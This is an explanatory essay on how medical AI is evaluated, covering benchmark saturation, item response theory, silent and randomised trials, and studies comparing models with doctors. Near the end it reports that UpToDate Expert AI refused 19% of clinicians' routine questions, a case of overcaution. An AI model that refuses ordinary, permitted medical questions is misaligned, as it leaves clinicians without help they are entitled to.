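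The method weights a correct answer in proportion to the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. If all questions discriminated equally, two models with the same number of correct answers on the same test would get the same ability estimate, even if one of them had solved the hardest problems. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks.

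Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied the method to 71 models and 1,100 questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks, 100 on each of 11 topics. They first removed questions that did not seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, which left 645. The fitted formula correctly predicted 83.3% of the answers that were not used to fit it. The team did not compare this with a simple rule, such as predicting that a model will get a question right if most other models did, so it is unclear how much the method added.

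They also checked their ranking against six outside evaluations. It agreed with four of them more closely than a ranking by plain accuracy did, and with the other two equally closely. The differences were small, and none was statistically significant on its own. The four cases where it did better also came from only two sources, LMArena and MEDIC, so they are not independent evidence.

The results by topic may matter more to a hospital than the overall ranking. GPT-5 led on eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, twelfth overall, was almost a standard deviation ahead of it on communication skills. Luo and colleagues advise caution about that topic because only 31 of its questions remained after the screening.

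Item response theory can also shorten a test. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that chooses each question to suit the model's estimated ability so far. The questions came from a secret bank of 2,815 for Chinese medical students, and data from more than 40,000 of these students were used to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. With about 37 questions per model, the ability estimates for 38 models correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. But the models ranged from tiny to very large, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The program stopped once the standard error had fallen to 0.3, so two models' estimates would need to differ by about 0.8 for the difference to be statistically significant. That is too coarse to rank the leading models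 but good enough for quick screening and monitoring, the uses Zheng and colleagues recommend. They say the test does not replace clinical validation.

Statistical methods also can't recover information that the answers don't contain. A question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. If a model's ability is four units above the difficulty of a question with discrimination 1, the model will answer correctly 98% of the time, and it takes about 14 such questions to provide as much information as one well-matched question. The hardest question in the Chinese bank has a difficulty of only 1.44, so a strong enough model would find the whole bank easy, and someone would still have to write harder questions to measure it well.

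### A benchmark with a saturated level and two unsaturated ones

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented Med Evidence Bench in November 2026. The benchmark shows that medical questions can still be hard for the leading models. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and it gets no points for an item on which it makes a safety-critical error.

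| Level | Items | Task | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | Pick the answer that a guideline recommends | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | Answer a clinical question, given the facts it requires | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | Interpret a full laboratory report with no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

The first level was saturated from the start, since at most seven questions separated any two models. The same ten models' scores varied widely on the other two levels, and their rankings differed between those levels. OpenEvidence, a system developed for medicine, came seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the real-world ones, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. A hospital that saw only the guideline scores would have concluded that any of the ten models was suitable.

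In the real-world scenarios, the models were good at spotting the relevant findings, with an average score of 0.770. They scored only 0.165 for matching the findings to medical evidence and 0.160 for recommending what to do next.

Part of this weakness may come from the scoring. The prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, but a reply had to name a supporting source, most often a Chinese guideline, to earn the points for matching evidence. A model could therefore interpret a report correctly and still lose those points. Models that relied on equivalent international guidelines may have lost points too. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the levels differ in format and scoring as well as difficulty, so the drop from one level to the next does not reflect only how much harder practice is than recall.

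No physicians took the test, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. If good doctors would score 0.9, the models have much room to improve, but if doctors would score 0.5 because experts disagree about what belongs in a good reply, the best model is already near the practical ceiling. Some such disagreement is likely, since the physicians who checked the automated grading agreed least about whether a reply had applied the evidence properly. Med Evidence Bench is good evidence that a new test can distinguish between models that an older kind of question can't. It is unknown whether the differences it finds would matter to patients, and Zhao and colleagues say that only prospective studies can establish that.

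### Refreshing and retiring benchmarks

The main objection to this approach is that each new test will saturate too. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined 52 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as solved once a model had reached 80%. By that standard, 27 were solved, and all but two of the 25 unsolved ones dated from 2024 or 2025.

A new benchmark can lose its intended difficulty within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions in August 2026 on which the models of the time would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 models had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The test was still useful, however, because it still ranked models correctly.

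Few medical benchmarks have had the maintenance that might have kept them useful for longer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 of them with MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria covering everything from design to long-term maintenance. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers reviewed and corrected them. The audit found that 45 benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan and 49 did not address contamination. Fifty did not test robustness, such as whether a model can handle small changes to the input, and 51 did not test whether a model can express uncertainty.

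The reviewers worked only from public documents, so they counted any precaution a benchmark's makers hadn't documented publicly as missing. Chen and colleagues also concede that the scoring is partly subjective. Still, if four fifths of these benchmarks had no plan for upkeep, their decline is weak evidence that upkeep would fail to prevent it.

Some newer medical benchmarks replace their questions regularly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin* from recently published case reports and plan to update it twice a year. The first edition has 1,407 cases, and the best of 26 models solved 35.7% of them. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of the cases from before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, but its score was nearly ten percentage points lower on later cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) collects new cases from online medical communities every week, and 84% of the models tested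 on it did significantly worse on cases from after their cutoff.

Contamination would produce drops like these, although newer cases may also involve medical knowledge that postdates the models' training. In either case, scores on the old questions overstated how well the models performed on new ones.

Fresh questions counter memorisation, but a better model will also do better on new questions of the same kind, so benchmark makers have to raise the difficulty as well as replace the content. They might use automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for questions that a model gets wrong. But scores of 60% on a spring edition and 55% on a harder autumn edition can't be compared directly. If the two editions share some questions, researchers can use item response theory to place both on one scale and estimate whether a model's ability has changed.

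Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes, rotating hidden question sets, and larger tests. Their evidence that refreshing helps is weak. They tested the effects of age and size statistically, but for refreshing they only observed that some of the benchmarks that stayed unsaturated longest had changing or unusually broad content. They also want benchmark makers to decide before releasing a benchmark under what conditions they will revise or retire it.

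*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) automatically reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks. It combines many benchmarks into one score and weights each by the product of three numbers: how well the benchmark separates models, how many models have taken it, and how recent those models are. As the leading models' scores on a benchmark converge, the first number approaches zero, and so does the weight. Vals AI made the same decision manually when it stopped running MedQA.

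Dropping a saturated medical benchmark entirely would make it harder to notice when a model gets worse. MedQA can no longer rank the leading models, but a hospital would want to know if a new version of a model fell from 96% to 90%. A saturated benchmark can still serve as a minimum requirement after it stops being useful for comparing models.

Writing and checking new questions is affordable. 239 physicians spent about 1,772 hours reviewing LiveClin's questions, at a cost of about $42,000. Showing that new questions still predict how models perform with patients is harder, because it takes clinical records, a hospital willing to run the comparison, and time. The check of MedQA that Alaa and colleagues published in 2025 covered GPT-4 and Llama 3, although o1 was already out. A benchmark that changes every six months would need a new check of this kind about as often.

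## The view that only studies of real use can justify deployment

A benchmark measures only a model's answers, not what doctors do with them or whether patients get better, even if hospitals have checked the benchmark against their own records. In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) would therefore use benchmarks only to develop methods and pick promising candidates, and would base deployment decisions on other evidence, such as prospective studies.

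An earlier version of the paper's abstract stated that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness for deployment, while the later version states that they "fundamentally cannot" establish it. Evidence of how well scores have predicted results in practice can support the first claim, but the second is stronger and needs an argument about what every benchmark leaves out.

### What a benchmark leaves out

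*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence about patient care makes assumptions that the benchmark doesn't check. Some are about the task, for example that users describe their problem clearly in a single message. A better benchmark can address these by using longer and messier conversations. Others are about outcomes, for example that better answers lead to better health. No benchmark can settle these, because they depend on what people do after they read the answer.

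An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose doctors working alone make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A model makes 40 errors on the same cases, including 20 on cases the doctors also get wrong. The model could correct the doctors' other 30 errors, but it also gives wrong advice on 20 cases they would have got right. The first two rows of the table show this model with two groups of doctors. The third row shows a weaker model that makes 80 errors, again including 20 on cases the doctors also get wrong, but its errors are easy to spot.

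| Model and doctors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 errors; doctors accept half of its good advice and half of its bad advice | 15 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 45 |
| 40 errors; doctors accept 30% of its good advice and 60% of its bad advice | 9 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 53 |
| 80 errors; doctors accept half of its good advice and 5% of its bad advice | 15 of 30 | 3 of 60 | 38 |

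The more accurate model helps one group of doctors and harms the other, and the weaker model does the most good. This could explain how, as Zhang and colleagues claim, some systems with modest benchmark results have brought meaningful clinical benefits. Doctors do sometimes follow bad advice. In a randomised trial that Beger describes in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, clinicians' accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.3% when the AI was wrong.

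Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, objects particularly to exam questions. In a paper with Alaa and other colleagues, she points out that licensing exams are only a proxy for a person's readiness to practise. A medical graduate who passes has also spent years with patients, so the exam result is one piece of evidence among several. A model can pass without that experience.

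In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji says that much of the optimism about these systems was based on exam scores and is now leading people to try them on real patients. The less a test resembles the place where a system will be used, the harder it is to learn how the system fails there. But Raji wants hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they use and share anonymised data on how staff use them, so that researchers can build more realistic tests. She is therefore closer than Zhang and colleagues to those who want better benchmarks.

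### Benchmarks as a filter

Even people who would never accept a benchmark score as a reason to deploy a model find benchmarks useful for ruling models out. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but can't identify good ones.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks can also identify more promising methods. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks and on tasks that matter to clinicians. The algorithms ranked in much the same order on both kinds of task and across datasets, though the study used only two datasets. This supports using randomly generated tasks to choose candidates, but it doesn't show that the best candidate is good enough to use.

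Saturation makes benchmarks less useful even for choosing which models to study. If ten models score within a point of each other on MedQA, screening by score passes all ten, and a hospital still has to decide which one to study. People who want trials therefore also need benchmarks that distinguish between models.

### Two cases from before today's chatbots

The best-known failures involve older systems that each made one kind of prediction. These failures are weak evidence about how a current language model would perform, but they show what can go wrong when a system moves from testing to clinical use.

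Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

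Much of the difference came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so its flags could count as correct predictions even when doctors were already treating the patient. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use.

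The Michigan team also worked from past records, and testing against a better definition of sepsis was enough to expose the problem. This case is therefore weaker support for prospective studies than it may seem.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. Those results held up fairly well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. But a good AUROC did not prevent false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, the model would catch about 25 and raise roughly 160 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an alarm takes to check and whether an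 early warning leads to earlier treatment. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

Google tested a system in Thailand that screens for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system could give one in less than ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

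In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses in 11 clinics use a deep learning system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them as unclear. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours. An earlier test on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had used 25,326 "gradable" images, so it didn't show how often the system would reject an image.

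These problems were partly fixable. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the unreadable images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. The system also stayed accurate in clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. For disease that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, while the specialists who reviewed its work were 93.5% accurate and caught 84.8%. The laboratory result therefore predicted well how accurately the system would read a usable photograph, but it didn't reveal the problems with lighting, internet connections and referrals. Researchers found those by watching and interviewing nurses, which is much cheaper than a randomised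 trial.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on real patients' data as it arrives, but the patients' clinicians don't see its output. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened. Patients face little risk, since the model can't influence their care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

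The new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney images, where it reached 0.91. The original test could not have revealed the fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

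A silent trial can therefore find technical faults and show how accurate a model is on a particular hospital's patients. Local accuracy matters because hospitals differ. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version of Epic's sepsis model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of such local evidence as a major gap.

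But a silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the model, and in the example of the 1,000 cases their response determined whether the model did good or harm. A silent trial also needs a reliable record of the right answers. In Toronto, a kidney counted as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery. If the model had been better than the surgeons at deciding who needed an operation, some of its correct predictions would have counted as errors.

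Chatbots are harder to test silently because a patient's next message depends on the last reply. A hidden model can only respond to a conversation shaped by someone else's replies. Silent testing is therefore better suited to models that summarise records or check prescriptions.

The quality of silent trials also varies. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found that some used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), but the researchers are developing some and would like the trials to become mandatory.

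### Before-and-after studies

A hospital can compare its results from before and after clinicians start using a tool. This takes little extra work if the outcome is already in the records, and the comparison reflects how staff use the tool. However, other things change at the same time, so the tool may not be the cause of any difference.

The first wave of COVID-19 is an extreme example. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in that wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. If a hospital had switched on a new tool that month, a simple comparison with the month before would have made the tool appear responsible for harm caused by the pandemic.

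A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from other changes. Suppose errors fall from 5% to 4% at a hospital that adopts a tool, and from 5% to 4.3% at a similar hospital that doesn't. The best estimate of the tool's effect is then a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, and the other 0.7 would probably have happened anyway. But this assumes both hospitals would have followed the same trend without the tool, and hospitals that adopt AI early may also be improving in other ways.

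### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes the need for that assumption. Researchers decide by chance which patients, clinicians or clinics get the tool. If they assign enough of them, the groups differ systematically only in whether they have it. Assigning individual patients is simplest, but a doctor who uses the tool for one patient may remember its advice when treating another who was assigned to go without it. Researchers therefore often assign whole clinics.

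A good trial can show whether the tool changed patients' outcomes, including the effects of advice that doctors ignored or wrongly followed. But it can't show whether the result would hold in hospitals with different staff and software, and it usually can't detect very rare harms. It also tests only one version of a model.

High test scores have not reliably predicted the results of such trials. Marwaha and Kvedar's *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* cites a review of 65 trials of older AI tools. Nearly 40% found no benefit over standard care, although most of the tools had an excellent AUROC. But roughly 60% did find a benefit, and some of the other trials may have been too small to detect one.

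The required size is easy to estimate. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each arm of the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. If a tool lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases per arm.

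That is enough only if every case is independent, and cases handled by the same clinician tend to resemble each other because some clinicians make more errors than others. If the trial assigns clinicians rather than individual cases, and each clinician contributes m cases, the number of cases must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of variation due to differences between clinicians. With 100 cases per clinician and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. The required numbers are roughly as follows.

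| Error rate without the tool | With the tool | Cases per arm, independent | Cases per arm, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 | 20,100 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 28,400 | 84,600 |

The trial in the middle row takes about 200 clinicians per arm. The last row matches the accurate model's better result in the earlier example, where errors fell from 50 to 45 per 1,000. A trial with a few thousand cases could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

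Many researchers don't do this calculation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI products for analysing eye images, and only 22% of the studies included the calculation. Seven of the 36 products had no peer-reviewed evidence of their effectiveness.

### The objection that trials are slow and expensive

Randomised trials of language models are still rare. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. Critics say trials are rare because the standard is too expensive to meet. A trial comparing ten models with usual care would need 11 arms and about 74,000 cases to detect a one-point improvement, before allowing for clustering.

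Advocates reply that few models need a randomised trial. Benchmarks remove the weakest models, silent trials catch technical faults, and only the most promising models go on to a randomised trial. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials partly because randomised ones are expensive. This approach works well when benchmarks can separate the models. If a benchmark is saturated, silent trials would have to do most of the selection, and they can't show which model clinicians would use best.

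A large trial doesn't have to be slow. If 400 clinicians each see 20 suitable patients a day, they can supply 40,000 cases in a five-day week. Judging the cases takes longer. At ten minutes per case, physicians would need about 6,700 hours, nearly four times what physicians spent reviewing the questions for LiveClin. That is expensive, but a large health system or a leading AI company could afford it.

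The study of Epic's second sepsis model also suggests that much of the delay is avoidable. Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems, collected data on 54,420 hospital visits in two months. Yet the results appeared in February 2026, about four years after Epic released the model, and Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier external validation at several hospital systems. However, this study was easy to run quickly because it used routine records, had no randomisation and did not measure whether the alerts helped patients. A trial that follows patients for six months takes at least that long. The Digital Medicine Society notes in a report on the field that many systems described in the literature no longer reflect what is in use.

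Speed also depends on whether someone has a reason to run the study. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) call for shared national data, methods for rapid evaluation, and incentives to use them. Zhang and colleagues also want policy changes that reward clinically grounded evaluation. These remedies are plausible, but they are only proposals. Angus and colleagues say that evaluations of health AI are often extremely difficult or not required. They add that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the users' training and the setting, so a small hospital might have to repeat a study it can't afford.

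Reiter defends trials on the grounds that the medical community already expects them, ideally several, before accepting that a treatment works. A health system that skips them may spend years using a tool that does little good. But if the tool works, requiring a trial delays patients' access to it. In Thailand, the alternative to Google's system was a wait of up to ten weeks. A trial can avoid this delay for some patients by giving half of the clinics the tool immediately, though the other half still have to wait.

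Publishing evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the model's replacement came out. A rule that requires evidence before deployment would need someone to enforce it, and for many products nobody has that job. Angus and colleagues point out that companies can often avoid regulatory requirements by labelling consumer health apps as low-risk wellness products. When a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom at home, there is no hospital deployment decision for a trial to inform.

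## The view that high scores reflect competence and slow studies understate it

Patients and clinicians already use these models without waiting for trials, and some researchers think the evidence largely supports this use. In their view, saturation often simply reflects competence. When a student gets nearly every exam question right, teachers usually conclude that the student knows the subject rather than doubt the exam. Akhtar and colleagues accept this reasoning for AI models if the test is valid.

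MedQA is weak support for this argument because its answer key has errors and its cases are tidy. Studies in which doctors do the same task as the model provide better evidence. They can also make a saturated score informative. If every leading model scores 97% and experienced doctors score 75%, the test can't rank the models, but it shows that all of them beat doctors at that task.

### o1 in the emergency room

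The best-known comparison of this kind is by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They randomly selected patients who came to the emergency room of a large Boston hospital during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. For each of 79 patients, they extracted the information in the hospital's records at three stages. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine doctors each read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

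Two other doctors established the final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The team had put all the lists into the same format, and for about 84% of them the graders could not tell whether a human or a machine had written the list. The table shows how often a list included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

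| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published the final version in April 2026, without "superhuman" in the title. It covers 76 patients. According to epocrates, o1 scored 67.1% at the first stage and the two doctors scored 55.3% and 50.0%, so o1 led them by nine and 13 patients. The nine-patient lead could be due to chance, unless o1 and the higher-scoring doctor mostly missed the same patients.

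In the same study, an early version of o1 also outscored doctors on written cases. On 80 tasks graded on how well the diagnosis was explained, it got full marks 78 times and experienced doctors 28 times. On five cases about how to treat a patient, its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use the internet and reference works. Memorisation probably doesn't explain much of this. On 143 cases from a medical journal, the model included the right diagnosis among its suggestions 79.8% of the time for cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% for later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

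Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that the study definitively shows reasoning models can diagnose at the highest human level. That is a reasonable reading for diagnosis from written records, but the records already included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and, later, the emergency doctor's own reasoning. The two comparison doctors read the same notes, so the comparison was fair, but o1 did not have to find out anything from a patient. The two doctors were also not emergency specialists.

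Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, add that the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss. The emergency room study also left out patients who were sent home, even though discharging someone with an undetected heart attack is one of the worst mistakes an emergency room can make. Peter Brodeur himself warns in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the diagnosis right and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient.

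### Other comparisons from 2026

Other studies have found similar results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight comparisons with doctors, and the AI working alone scored higher in all of them. In one, a Google system and 21 primary care doctors managed, over several visits, the care of patients played by actors. Graders judged 95% of the system's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'. In another, AI models correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 past emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for doctors. Both papers appeared in 2026, but they tested models much weaker than today's. The Google system was built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the other study used GPT-4o and an early version of o1.

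Some studies have tested AI systems with real patients. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where its confidence was above a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. Leaving the uncertain cases out of the higher figure is defensible if a doctor handles them in practice. A bigger limitation is that the study selected encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis. In another study, Google's conversational system AMIE took histories from 100 urgent care patients, but clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and a physician supervised every conversation.

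The evidence of competence is therefore strong for ordinary cases with complete records, and much weaker for patients who leave out important information. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was complete, the models identified 5.2% of consultations as too early to decide. When only 20% of the information was left, this rose to 13.8%, but a careful doctor would have asked more questions far more often.

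### The objection that studies test old models

People who hold this view also argue that published studies make AI look worse than it is. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose made this complaint about an Oxford study, which found that people who used chatbots often ended up with wrong health advice. Roose pointed out that the study had tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models had since overtaken.

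This complaint is reasonable to the extent that newer models are usually better, because an old model's success is then good evidence about its successors, while its failure is weak evidence. The o1 result should therefore still count, and many of the bad results should count for less. But this reasoning assumes that models improve at everything, and progress in the o1 study was uneven. The early version of o1 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the treatment cases, but it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss. If a failure comes from something developers haven't worked on, it may persist in newer models.

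Some critics go further and question whether academic studies of these products are worth doing. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of five AI products that researchers had last tested in February. Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, called the comparison "already obsolete" and argued that accuracy would matter less to buyers than speed and access to patients' records. But the law professor Julia Powles told Axios that without outside studies, the only checks on AI systems are the companies' own. Much of the delay came from journal publishing, which took more than six months from submission. Researchers can avoid most of that delay by posting a preprint.

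### The cost of waiting

If the models are as good as the scores suggest, delaying their use also harms patients. Brodeur and colleagues argue that wider use of AI might reduce the enormous costs of diagnostic error, delay and lack of access to care. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, they expect it to be particularly useful where specialists are scarce. Even a decent model would benefit a patient who cannot reach a doctor.

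How strong this argument is depends on the chance that a tool helps and on how long it will be in use. Recall the model that reduced errors from 50 to 45 per 1,000 cases with one group of doctors and raised them to 53 with another. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 cases a year and thinks there is a probability p that its own doctors are like the first group. A one-year trial would settle the question, and the hospital would use the tool for five years if it started now. The expected number of errors prevented is

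Start now: 5 × [5p − 3(1 − p)] = 40p − 15

Trial first: 4 × 5p = 20p

Starting now is better than waiting only if p is above 75%. But if the tool will be replaced after a year and the trial provides no evidence about its successor, the result comes too late to be useful. Starting now is then better than not using the tool if 5p − 3(1 − p) is positive, which means p only has to be above 37.5%. So rapid replacement of models weakens the case for waiting, unless evidence about one version also holds for the next.

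Poor existing care weakens it too. If the tool could prevent 20 errors per 1,000 cases instead of five, the five-year threshold would fall from 75% to 43%. A high benchmark score is a reason to raise p, but p also depends on what clinicians do with the model's advice.

A study in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics shows why p can be hard to estimate even where help is badly needed. The AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reports that it corrected potentially risky decisions by clinicians in about 8% of almost 1,500 encounters. Sivanathan and colleagues report that it also gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and that clinicians fully or partly followed these 59% of the time, although a follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. These figures don't show whether the tool did more good than harm, because they don't measure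 how serious the clinicians' and the AI's errors were.

### The Nature Medicine comparison

A hospital that accepts that AI is competent still has to choose between a general-purpose model and a tool built for clinicians, such as UpToDate Expert AI or OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with references. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a health system in New York, compared the two types of product in the *Nature Medicine* paper that Prasad dismissed. The journal also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File* (2026), which describes the study in detail.

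The team tested the products on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. They also used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal GPT tool during routine care, and added Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries in its search engine, for comparison. Twelve physicians rated the six answers to each of these 100 questions without knowing which product had produced them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 annotations. The table combines their ratings with the benchmark scores reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

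| Product | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The HealthBench scores are far higher than those OpenAI publishes for its own models, probably because the team used only single-message prompts and graded the answers differently. The scores are useful only for comparing the products in this study.

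All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They often disagreed about individual answers, usually by one point, but their overall rankings were similar. The products did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information, though with 100 questions each the study could have detected only large differences.

UpToDate's low rating may largely reflect caution. It refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general-purpose models. If a refusal earned one point on every criterion, the answers it did give would average about 3.7, as high as Gemini's. The physicians' written notes on low-rated answers also support this explanation. Excluding refusals, they recorded 20 problems with UpToDate's answers, 21 with GPT-5.2's and 52 with OpenEvidence's. Whether refusing is a fault depends on the question, which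 a single average doesn't show.

### The reviewers' concern about circularity

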